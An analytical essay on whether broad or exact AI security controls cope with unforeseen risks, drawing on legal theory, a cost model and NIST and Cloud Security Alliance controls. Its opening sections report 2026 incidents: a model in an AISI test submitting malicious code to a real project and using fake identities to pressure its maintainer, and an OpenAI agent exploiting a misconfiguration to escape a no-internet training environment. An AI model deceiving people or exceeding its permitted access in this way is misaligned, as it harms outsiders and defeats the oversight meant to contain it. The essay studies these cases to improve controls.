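The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models, in some cases by having an AI agent look for a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models attempted such tasks in 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

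Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Some of the tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

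AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier generations of models but, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A longer list of risks wouldn't have helped much, but a fixed date for reviewing the judgement might have.

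AISI (2026) and Anthropic published follow-up investigations in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

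Requiring evaluators to tell a model which people are real would therefore probably have changed little. An explicit ban on contacting outsiders might have worked better, but AISI had not given the agents one because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed it.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Someone who had compiled a list of risks after testing only those three models would have had much less reason to include this behaviour.

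### OpenAI's training incident in September 2026

The second incident happened during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an OpenAI agent system gained access to the web from an environment that was supposed to have none, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and later resumed it without internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the model had exploited a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

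By September, OpenAI knew this kind of risk well. In July, several of its models escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company tightened its network restrictions and monitoring before the September incident.

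OpenAI had also cut the number of connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI had AI agents attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. Even a permitted connection can have flaws that nobody has listed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented isolating models as one layer of defence alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

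### Comparing the named threats with the broad clauses

For each of the two incidents, one can ask whether a named threat or a broad clause covered what happened, and whether the clause would have required anyone to act differently. The answers can only be illustrative, because hindsight makes it easy to read an incident into an older text, and a duty to minimise risk covers almost any accident once it has happened. Two widely reported failures are also a biased sample, because an attack that a listed control prevented would seldom make the news.

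The threats in the table come from OpenAI's 2025 framework. That framework did not bind AISI, so for the July test it shows only which threats one leading developer had named by then.

| | AISI, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Closest named threats** | Cybersecurity; long-range autonomy | Undermining safeguards; long-range autonomy |
| **Broad clause** | Tailor the test environment to the design of the evaluation | Sufficiently minimise risks during development |
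| **Would the clause have required something different?** | Only on a strict reading | Probably not |

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is less helpful in both cases because nobody had attacked these models. Vassilev's theorem also doesn't apply directly, since nobody had written an adversarial prompt.

OpenAI's categories cover part of what happened at AISI. Submitting malicious code to a software project involves cybersecurity capabilities, and the agent worked for a long time without supervision. The attempt to deceive the maintainer fits less well, because OpenAI had decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those measures mostly concern people who use a model to influence others, not an agent that does so on its own initiative.

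The broad clause in the July case comes from AISI's guidelines on sandboxing (keeping a program in an isolated environment), which recommend tailoring the sandbox to the design of the evaluation. On a lenient reading, AISI complied, because it configured the sandbox to test what a capable attacker with internet access could do. On a strict reading, the agents needed the internet only to download tools, so AISI should have limited them to the sites that provide them. When AISI published its report in August, it was using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It evidently knew how to apply the stricter reading, but the guideline had not led it to do so here.

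In October, AISI set a stronger aim, writing that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". The July set-up would not have met this standard, because its safety depended partly on the agents not misusing their internet access. But AISI wrote this after the incident, so it isn't evidence that broad wording can anticipate one. NIST's rule of denying network traffic by default is a better example, because it predates the July test. Under that rule, AISI would have had to justify each connection, although it could have argued that a realistic test needed the open internet.

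In the September case, "undermining safeguards" fairly describes a model that gets around a network restriction. In 2025, however, this was one of the areas for which OpenAI had not yet finished threat models or tests. The broad clause would have applied only if the model had reached a Critical threshold. Even then, OpenAI's leadership, which receives recommendations from an internal advisory group and answers to a committee of the board, would have decided what "sufficiently" meant. Under the clause, the leadership could have argued in early September that a restricted network with close monitoring was sufficient, and in October that only training without internet access was.

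The requirement that failed in September was exact, because the environment was supposed to have no internet access. A longer list of threats would not have corrected the misconfiguration, and a broader clause would have done so only if it had led somebody to check the network settings.

The clause may have achieved more in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security controls. It paused because the model might be Critical, and it did not need to predict exactly what Astra would do. This is the best example in either case of broad wording leading to action before a particular harm occurred. But it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed, because the Hugging Face breach had just given OpenAI another strong reason to be careful.

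The framework has changed much more slowly than Vassilev's remedy would require. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, updated it in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it wanted to revise it again, with about sixteen months between each step. Monitoring can respond faster. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 28, when it detected unusual data transfers. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, whereas OpenAI had such monitoring in September and the alert came within 15 minutes.

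## How broad wording covers cases its authors did not foresee

Legislators cannot list every case a law should cover, so they often leave part of its meaning for someone to settle later. A deliberately broad AI security control can do the same. This helps against an unforeseen risk only if whoever settles the meaning knows more than the drafter did and settles it early enough to prevent some of the harm.

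### Legal rules and legal standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a legal rule, because drivers can find out exactly what it requires before they set off. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a legal standard, and a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable for the road and the weather.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, compared the costs of legal rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges their actions. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

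A law's level of detail is separate from whether it is a rule or a legal standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, asks both how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour and whether lawmakers supply that detail at the start or a court supplies it after people have acted. "Log every command that an AI agent runs" draws no distinctions between commands, but it is a rule because its content is complete when it is issued. "Log commands where appropriate" is a legal standard, but an assessor applying it might distinguish very finely between commands, for example between those that open a customer's file and those that only count the files.

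Broad wording can cover an unforeseen case either as a broad rule, if the drafters drew no distinction that leaves the case out, or as a legal standard, if someone can reasonably decide later that the standard covers it. Legal standards are harder to defend because they depend on that later decision.

### Open texture

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the best-known explanation of why drafters cannot settle every case in advance. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce it but not remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

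The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had already argued that language is necessarily open-textured. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language in its rules. Hart gives a reason to think it does. He argues that drafters are handicapped by what he calls ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim, and more exact language would remove neither.

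Ignorance of fact is the simpler handicap. If the world had a limited number of features and drafters knew every way they could combine, they could write a rule for each combination, but nobody knows that much.

When drafters cannot foresee every case, the aim of their rule is also indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet mattered more than driving there. They never decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, because the question had not occurred to them. Whoever decides that case has to weigh the two, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite and settles part of what "vehicle" means in it.

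The same thing can happen with a control such as "Do not let AI agents send confidential data outside the company." Suppose the drafter was thinking of emails and file uploads, but an agent asks another firm's chatbot for help with a bug and describes how the customer database is organised, without copying any records. A longer definition of "confidential data" would have helped only if the drafter had thought of this case, and someone would still have had to decide how much secrecy the company should give up for help with bugs.

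Drafters can try to remove the uncertainty by fixing a definition and applying it in every case. Hart calls this formalism and objects that it settles future cases "in the dark", so the rule will cover some cases that its drafters would have wanted to leave out. A fixed definition can also cover too little. NIST's definition of malicious code, for example, did not cover prompt injection.

Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), reads Hart as saying that open texture is an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors did not foresee. Hart does say that we should not want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. But he also thinks that every legal system has to compromise between flexibility and certainty, and that law consists largely of definite rules that people can apply without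 a fresh judgement each time.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law and, more tentatively, that the resulting uncertainties are not trivial or marginal. If he is right, people who draft security controls can choose where and how much to be vague, but they cannot avoid vagueness altogether. This doesn't show that vagueness is useful.

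A better argument for broad wording is that exact requirements can be arbitrary. "Retest the model every 30 days" is easy to follow, but the risk does not change on the thirtieth day. A firm that retrains its model on day 2 should probably test it on day 3, while an unchanged model may not need another test for months. "Retest after any change that could affect safety" is vaguer but closer to the reason for testing.

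An arbitrary rule does little harm when people mainly need to do the same thing. Hart's example is which side of the road to drive on. Either side would do, but it matters a great deal that the law clearly chooses one. The format of an incident report is probably similar, since investigators can compare reports more easily if every firm uses the same format. By contrast, how well a model should be isolated depends much more on the particular model.

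### Leaving the decision to somebody who knows more

Open texture leaves a decision for someone to make later. Hart describes two techniques that legislators use when cases vary too much for a simple rule.

Lawmakers can set a very general requirement, such as a fair price or a safe system of work, and tell an administrative body that knows the industry to write the detailed rules. The body may hold an inquiry and hear arguments before it decides. Hart adds that it may be best to delay penalties until the body has specified what counts as fair or safe, so that firms are not punished for guessing wrong.

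The other technique leaves each person to decide what to do, and a court can correct the decision later. Hart's example is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A driver who expects traffic would typically stop, look and listen. But this is useless if looking would not help to avoid the danger, and it may be wrong if the driver is taking someone to hospital who is bleeding to death. The aim is to require precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and nobody can work out that balance for every case in advance. The drawback is that people may learn what they should have done only afterwards, from a court.

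Hart says this second technique suits situations that vary a lot but have features familiar from common experience. Most judges and jurors have a fair idea of what careful driving looks like, but very few know how a careful firm isolates an AI agent from the internet. For a new kind of agent, there may be no common experience yet. Hart's account therefore supports giving decisions about new AI risks to a specialist body rather than relying on a general duty of reasonable care, at least until people have more experience with the technology.

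A blank in a NIST control also delegates a decision, but to the organisation that has to comply. That organisation usually knows its system better than any outsider, but it also pays for the safeguards, which gives it a reason to choose weak ones, especially when most of the harm would fall on others. Its knowledge can also go out of date, as AISI's judgement about internet access had by the July 2026 incident.

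Letting an assessor settle the meaning of a control later need not let the control mean whatever the assessor wants. Hart makes a similar point about courts by comparing them to an official scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. A game in which the score was whatever the scorer chose would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

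This is a good answer for wording that has clear cases. If a control says "Maintain adequate safeguards for AI systems", an assessor who passed a firm with no safeguards would be making a mistake. But Hart admits that under very general requirements the clear cases tend to be extremes that seldom come up, and the difficult cases lie between them. Two honest assessors could disagree about most real firms without either being plainly wrong, which makes the control fairly close to scorer's discretion.

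### Safe harbours just outside a list

When a rule lists exactly what it forbids, conduct just outside the list becomes a safe harbour, meaning that a person can be sure it does not break the rule. Suppose a control requires staff to review every data transfer larger than 10 gigabytes. An employee who wants to steal data can send it in 9.9-gigabyte pieces. A firm that finds the reviews tedious can split up its ordinary transfers in the same way and still comply.

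If the control instead covers "unusually large or frequent transfers", the firm cannot be certain that any such trick is safe. A cautious firm will review somewhat more than it thinks a strict assessor would demand. The vague wording makes firms think about the purpose of the control, whereas an exact threshold would let them consider only the number.

Broad wording restrains only people who care whether they break the control. A thief worries about setting off the alarm, which needs a definite threshold however the control is worded. Vague wording can still help a little, because it lets each firm choose its own threshold, keep it secret and change it. If a published standard set the threshold at 10 gigabytes for every firm, a thief could look it up.

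The uncertainty will also lead some firms to review far too many transfers and others to give up a useful AI tool because they cannot tell what an assessor would accept. It will not make a careless firm more careful if nobody checks.

Denial by default removes safe harbours, as vague wording does, because a program may not use any connection that isn't listed. When drafters can list what is permitted without blocking too much useful work, they get much of the benefit of vague wording and keep a clear test of compliance.

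### Contracts that leave things out on purpose

Economists have asked why people leave events out of contracts when they could easily have described them. Few contracts had a clause about a pandemic in 2020, for example. The effort of writing clauses explains some of these gaps, but a pandemic is not very difficult to define, and after 2020 everybody knew that one could happen. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More Is Less* (2024), knew of no evidence that people were rushing to add such clauses. (This Hart is the economist Oliver Hart, not the legal philosopher.)

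Their explanation is that naming one event in a contract can make it harder to agree about the events it does not name. In their model, a buyer always wants a basic product and sometimes needs an add-on. The buyer and seller can describe, in terms a court could check, only some of the situations in which the buyer will need the add-on. They can sign a simple contract for the basic product and negotiate about the add-on if the need arises, or sign a fuller contract that also fixes a price for the add-on in the situations they can describe.

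Each side in a negotiation has an idea of a fair price. A side that gets a worse deal than it feels entitled to is aggrieved and keeps to the letter of the contract but not its spirit, at the other side's expense. This is called "shading", and the further apart these ideas of a fair price are, the greater the loss from it.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart give a numerical example with one cost unspecified. If that cost is 9, the add-on has these values and costs.

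| Situation | Does the fuller contract cover it? | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| B | Yes | 13 | 9 |
| C | No | 50 | 40 |

Suppose both sides believe in splitting gains equally, and situation C occurs. The add-on then creates a gain of 10. Under the simple contract, both sides think 45 is a fair price, so they have nothing to argue about.

Now suppose they had signed the fuller contract, with a price of 9 for the add-on in situations A and B. The seller points out that she would have made a profit of 3 in A. The gain in C is 6 larger than in A, so she adds half the difference and asks for 40 + 3 + 3 = 46. The buyer points out that she would have made no profit in B, where the gain is also 6 smaller than in C, and offers 40 + 0 + 3 = 43. They are now 3 apart, and no other price in the clause would have brought them closer.

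The simple contract is better when the two sides have very similar ideas about fairness, as they do here, or when the named event is very unlikely and covers widely different situations. The fuller contract is better when the named event is so precise that it leaves hardly any room to choose a convenient comparison, or when the sides already disagree so strongly that another comparison can hardly make things worse.

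The same problem could arise if a contract between an AI developer and a customer promises cheap retraining after a data poisoning attack, and the model then gets worse because customers' habits have changed. The developer and the customer may both compare this situation to the one in the poisoning clause, but disagree about who should pay. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart think a court that focuses on a contract's text would probably also treat a clause about one event as relevant to another. Similarly, if a security standard lists attacks but omits model theft, a firm might argue that the drafters would have mentioned it had they wanted protection against it.

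But the model supports a narrower claim than defenders of vague wording need. Its parties can foresee and describe the event they leave out, so the model is mainly another reason why a gap in a document is poor evidence that its drafters failed to foresee something. The simple contract also isn't vague, since it states exactly what the seller must supply and does not mention the add-on. The model also depends on two parties who can negotiate when something new happens, whereas a firm that applies a NIST control usually has nobody to negotiate with.

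Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart discuss two other results that are closer to the case for broad controls. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud found that people may put off thinking about unlikely events and instead delegate by agreeing on who will have control, particularly when their interests are aligned. A firm's interests are fairly well aligned with a drafter's when the firm would lose its own secrets, but less so when strangers would bear the loss. Bernheim and Whinston showed that leaving one part of a contract open can improve another part of the deal that no court can check. For example, if a contract fixes the price but not the quantity, the seller has a reason to supply good quality so that the buyer will order more.

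### What a rule and a legal standard cost

A simple model similar to Kaplow's comparison adds up the cost of writing a control, the cost of applying it and the losses from getting cases wrong to show when a legal standard is worth the extra trouble.

Cost of a rule = Pᵣ + N(aᵣ + qL)

Cost of a legal standard = Pₛ + N(aₛ + eL)

P is the cost of drafting, N is the number of cases, and a is the cost of applying the text to one case. The rule misses a share q of cases, and people applying the legal standard get a share e wrong. Each miss or error causes a loss of L.

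Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $500,000 to draft and $1,000 per case to apply. A legal standard costs $50,000 to draft but $10,000 per case to apply, because someone has to judge each case. There are 100 cases, each miss or error costs $200,000, and people misapply the legal standard in 8% of cases.

| Cases the rule misses (q) | Errors under the legal standard (e) | Cost of the rule | Cost of the legal standard |
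|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | $1.6 million | $2.65 million |
| 10.25% | 8% | $2.65 million | $2.65 million |
| 20% | 8% | $4.6 million | $2.65 million |
| 20% | 18% | $4.6 million | $4.65 million |

The rule is much cheaper than the legal standard when its drafters foresaw nearly everything. The two cost the same when the rule misses 10.25% of cases, and the standard saves almost $2 million when the rule misses 20%. These savings are the economic case for using broad wording to cover unforeseen risks.

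Setting the two costs equal and rearranging them shows what the result depends on. The legal standard is cheaper when

q − e > [(aₛ − aᵣ) − (Pᵣ − Pₛ)/N] / L

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 2.25%, so the rule has to miss at least 2.25 percentage points more cases than people would get wrong under the legal standard. Showing that a list has many gaps isn't enough, because people who apply broader wording also make mistakes.

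The choice between a rule and a legal standard also depends on the number of cases. With only 10 cases, the standard saves enough on drafting that it can be the better choice even if its error rate is almost 18 points higher than the rule's. With millions of cases, drafting costs hardly matter, and the standard is better only if the rule's error rate is at least about 4.5 points higher than the standard's. NIST's catalogue applies to a great many systems, so saving drafting effort is a poor reason to word it vaguely.

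If each failure costs $20 million instead of $200,000, the required difference with 100 cases falls from 2.25 points to about 0.02. For very serious harms, the costs of drafting and applying the text hardly matter, and the better wording is the one that leads to fewer failures.

The model assumes that people make no mistakes in applying the rule to the cases it covers. It treats every error as equally harmful, although blocking a harmless agent usually does much less damage than letting a dangerous one through. It also measures only the total loss. If every firm follows the same list, one unlisted attack can hit all of them at once, whereas firms that make their own judgements may not all make the same mistake. A government might reasonably accept a higher total loss to avoid having every firm hit at once.

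### When new cases are also hard to judge

The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to broad wording. A case that drafters did not foresee is likely to be unfamiliar to the people who apply the control, so they may get it wrong too. Novelty can therefore raise both q and e. If the rule misses 20% of cases and people misapply the legal standard in 18%, the legal standard costs $4.65 million and no longer has an advantage over the rule.

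A control that required protection against "all harmful inputs" would have covered prompt injection even before researchers described it. But a security team that had never heard of prompt injection would probably have missed the attack, because it would have kept scanning emails for viruses without checking what the text might make a language model do.

Defenders of broad wording rightly reply that the people who apply a control act later than those who draft it. Once researchers publish an attack, firms under a broad control must deal with it at once, while firms under a list don't have to until somebody revises the list, although sensible ones may act anyway. Revisions can take more than a year, as with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and an attacker could do a lot of damage in that time.

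With the invented figures used here, broad wording is cheaper than a rule only if people come to understand a new kind of risk within about the first 30 of 100 cases. The rule misses 20% of cases, as before, and costs $4.6 million. Under the legal standard, people get 40% of cases wrong until they understand the risk, and 8% afterwards. If they understand it after 20 cases, the average error rate is 14.4% and the standard costs $3.93 million. If it takes them 40 cases, the average is 20.8% and the cost is $5.21 million.

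A court may understand an attack perfectly three years later, but its judgment will not bring back the stolen data. The judgment can still help other firms if they hear about it and change what they do, whereas they learn nothing from a case settled in secret. A series of such judgments can gradually make a vague duty more exact.

Drafters can also revise a list faster. If researchers describe an attack in February and NIST adds it in March, the rule will miss few cases, and broad wording adds little except during that month. Broad wording therefore helps most when people understand new risks quickly but revise documents slowly. If nobody understands a risk, neither broad nor exact wording helps much, unless an exact measure, such as blocking unapproved connections, happens to stop it.

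### Where broad wording does better

Hart explains why fixed rules work well in some areas. Killing a person is so serious that very few circumstances change how we regard it, so the law can forbid it and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence. A vague duty to show "due respect for human life" would add little. In the cost model, q is low here because one easily recognised fact nearly always decides the case.

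For some AI risks, such as an outsider copying a company's most capable model without permission, it hardly matters how or why it happens. Drafters can forbid unapproved copying with an exact rule, even though they cannot list every method of theft. Vague wording would make the rule harder to check and would cover few additional cases.

How much freedom to give an agent depends on what it can do, which systems it can reach, who would suffer if it failed and how quickly a person could stop it. These factors vary between uses, and a new model can change several at once. An exact rule about the number of actions an agent may take without approval would be too strict for a program that sorts photographs and possibly much too lenient for one that controls a power station. A legal standard therefore has an advantage here, provided that the people who apply it know the system, learn about new risks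 in time and have a reason to act on what they learn.

Hart also points out that a rule is still a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may break that promise in order to help a person who is dangerously ill, but this does not leave people free to decide afresh whether to keep each promise. A control could likewise require approval for every payment an agent makes "unless delay would cause serious harm". This vague exception would cover emergencies nobody has thought of, while the requirement for ordinary payments would stay exact. An assessor would have to think hard only about payments for which the firm claimed an emergency.

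## How implementers and assessors turn loose wording into measures

A broadly worded control has no effect until somebody turns it into settings on a particular system. For AC-6, Least Privilege, in NIST's catalogue, this takes several steps, and people who understand the control equally well can disagree on most of them.

### From a principle to a list of permissions

AC-6 requires organisations to follow the principle of least privilege, allowing users, or programs acting for them, only the authorised access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST's task force wrote this sentence for information systems in general, so it cannot specify what any particular user needs.

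In its draft overlay for predictive AI, NIST adds discussion that extends least privilege to machines, including AI agents. It suggests giving every training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, so that no two share a login. NIST also expects permissions to change over the life of a model. A grammatical slip makes one of the most useful suggestions unclear. NIST writes that organisations "consider assigning" separate identities "and restricts service accounts" to specific datasets, model files and computing resources, so a reader can't tell whether organisations should restrict those accounts or only consider it.

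The discussion still leaves the organisation to decide who needs what. One of the draft's two uses is predictive maintenance, in which a model forecasts equipment failures from sensor data and the system creates work orders automatically. Suppose a water company has such a model for its pumps and adds an AI agent that acts on the forecasts. The company's security and maintenance teams each draft a list of permissions for the agent.

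| | Security team's list | Maintenance team's list |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's task** | Propose repairs | Get failing pumps repaired |
| **Sensor data** | Read the last 90 days, pumps only | Read all years, all equipment |
| **Work orders** | Draft them for a supervisor to issue | Issue them |
| **Spare parts** | See what is in stock | Order parts costing up to $500 each |
| **Repair records used to retrain the model** | No access | Add completed repairs |

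Each team can argue that its list complies with AC-6 because the list allows only what the agent needs for the task in the top row. Most of the disagreement is about the task, which AC-6 leaves the organisation to define. If the company had described the task as "run the maintenance department", almost any access would count as necessary.

The teams could disagree even if they agreed on the task. Suppose the agent makes slightly fewer mistakes when it can compare a pump's readings with ten years of data. "Necessary" can mean either needed to do the job well or needed to do it at all, so the maintenance team will say the old data is necessary and the security team will say it isn't.

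Their choices also affect harms that neither team has thought of. With the maintenance team's permissions, an agent that goes wrong for any reason could spend $100,000 a day by ordering 200 parts at $500 each, because the team limited the price of each part but not total spending. It could also record repairs that never happened, and the model would then learn from those false records. With the security team's permissions, the agent could do little more than send a supervisor bad proposals or leave out good ones. But those permissions slow down urgent repairs, and they protect much less if the supervisor approves everything without reading it.

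The system owner chooses between the lists, and the authorising official accepts the remaining risk. By then, people at the water company have made nearly all the decisions that determine how much AC-6 protects. The drafters contributed the requirement that somebody justify each permission.

### Filling in the blanks

AC-6(7), an enhancement of AC-6, has two organisation-defined parameters. It requires an organisation to review the privileges of certain roles or classes of users at a certain frequency, and to remove or reassign privileges where necessary. The organisation decides which users and how often. The water company might complete the first part like this:

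*Review every 30 days the privileges assigned to AI agents and to the staff who administer them, to validate the need for such privileges.*

An assessor then judges the company against the completed sentence.

The number of days between reviews can make a large difference. Suppose the company lets the agent order up to $1,000 of parts a day during a busy winter and forgets to withdraw the permission afterwards. If the need is equally likely to end at any point between two reviews, the agent keeps the permission for an average of half the interval after the need ends. The agent could spend $15,000 in that time if reviews are 30 days apart, since half the interval is 15 days, or $182,500 over about six months if reviews are yearly.

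Most readers would notice a value as weak as 1,825 days, or five years, but a weak value in the other blank is harder to spot. If the company wrote "system administrators", it could review their privileges every week, never review the agent's, and still comply with a control that looks strict.

NIST could make weak values less likely by proposing its own, but it proposes none in the draft's entry for AC-6. It also leaves the interval between vulnerability scans blank. There, however, it tells organisations to base the interval on a risk assessment, which an assessor can compare with the interval chosen. The draft's entry on system monitoring lets organisations set the thresholds for notifying staff of alerts. A company that sets these thresholds by the severity of known attacks may never learn of odd behaviour that matches none of those attacks.

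NIST has good reason to leave these blanks open, since systems differ so much. The authorising official can reject a system whose values are too weak, but this safeguard depends on the official noticing one weak value in a plan that may contain hundreds.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST's companion volume for assessors, SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022), divides each control into determination statements, and the assessor finds each one either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For AC-6(7), the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined a frequency and the users to review, whether it carries out the reviews at that frequency, and whether it removes or reassigns privileges where necessary. An organisation that sets a frequency of once every 1,825 days satisfies the statement about frequency,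 because the statement only requires that a frequency be defined.

The main AC-6 control has only one determination statement, which repeats the control in almost the same words, so the assessor still has to decide what access the agent needs. Dividing a control into determination statements is useful when the control has several parts, but it does not make a vague word more exact.

Under SP 800-53A, assessors can examine documents, settings and logs, interview the people responsible, and test whether a mechanism behaves as it should. For each control, NIST lists what to examine, whom to interview and what to test, and assessors select from the list. They also choose how deeply and how widely to look, from "basic" to "comprehensive". Two assessors may therefore assess the same agent quite differently even if they agree on what the control's wording means.

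Suppose the water company chose the security team's list. An assessor could examine the agent's settings to confirm that only a supervisor can issue work orders. In an interview, the supervisor might admit to approving them fifty at a time without reading them, which would not appear in any document. To test the agent's access, the assessor could log in with its credentials and try to order a part, open the payroll records or load a web page, without having to explain why an agent might do any of these things. If any attempt worked, the agent would have access that nobody had authorised.

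Testing matters because a system's actual permissions can differ from the ones people believe it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An assessor who read the instructions and interviewed the people who wrote them might well have concluded that the models had no internet access, but trying to load a web page would have revealed the connection.

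Anthropic's search for these cases was also incomplete. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it was assembling transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety, when it noticed a set the search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no others as severe as those four.

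### The Cloud Security Alliance's control on agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, has a catalogue of AI controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The group's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) accompanies version 1.1 and covers organisations that use AI services or applications. Control AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents."

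The control is worded so broadly that a boundary could be a firewall rule, a spending limit, or an instruction telling the agent to stay out of the payroll records. The control does not specify how strong the boundary has to be or what it should keep the agent away from.

The guideline is much more definite. An auditor who follows it takes five steps:

1. Verify that the organisation's acceptable use policy covers agents and that staff know about it.
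2. Confirm that employees receive training on the capabilities and risks of agents before they use them.
3. Review how the organisation approves agent tools, and check that it bases approvals on documented risk assessments.
4. Check that the organisation monitors the use of these tools for policy violations, inappropriate actions and unexpected behaviour.
5. Evaluate whether the organisation requires vendors to document their products' agent features and the controls on them.

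In these steps, the auditor mostly checks paperwork. The auditor never tries to make an agent cross a boundary and does not have to confirm that a technical boundary exists. The water company could pass with a policy, a training course, a signed risk assessment, a monitoring tool and a folder of vendors' documents, even if its agent was using an administrator's password. The monitoring step comes closest to testing protection, because a company that watches for unexpected behaviour may notice harm that nobody has described, though possibly only after the agent has done the damage.

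The guideline makes the control easier to assess, since two auditors would probably agree on whether a training course exists. It does this by replacing a difficult question about the agent with easier questions about the company's procedures. A company preparing for an audit will work on those procedures, so the exact guideline may lead it to do less than a conscientious reader of the vague control would.

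Customers often cannot inspect an agent they buy, which explains the step about vendors' documents. But they decide which of their own systems the agent can reach, and an auditor could test that in an afternoon using the agent's credentials.

Other guidelines in the same document are better. For the control on validating inputs, the Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to check that the customer regularly has a red team attack its defences and uses the findings to improve them. For the control on outputs, the red team's exercises should cover "excessive agency", which roughly means an agent having or using more power than its job requires. Even for red teaming, the auditor mainly checks that somebody else has done the tests. The guideline for basic application security includes checking whether access policies enforce least privilege. An auditor who worked through the whole matrix might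 therefore discover the administrator's password, though probably not while assessing the control on agent boundaries.

### METR's review of a broad safety claim

Assessors sometimes have to judge claims far broader than "the agent cannot order parts". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is "very unlikely". Another is "Threat modeling is sufficient", or in effect that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This second claim is very hard to check, because an assessor who could name a missing threat would already have foreseen it.

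In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

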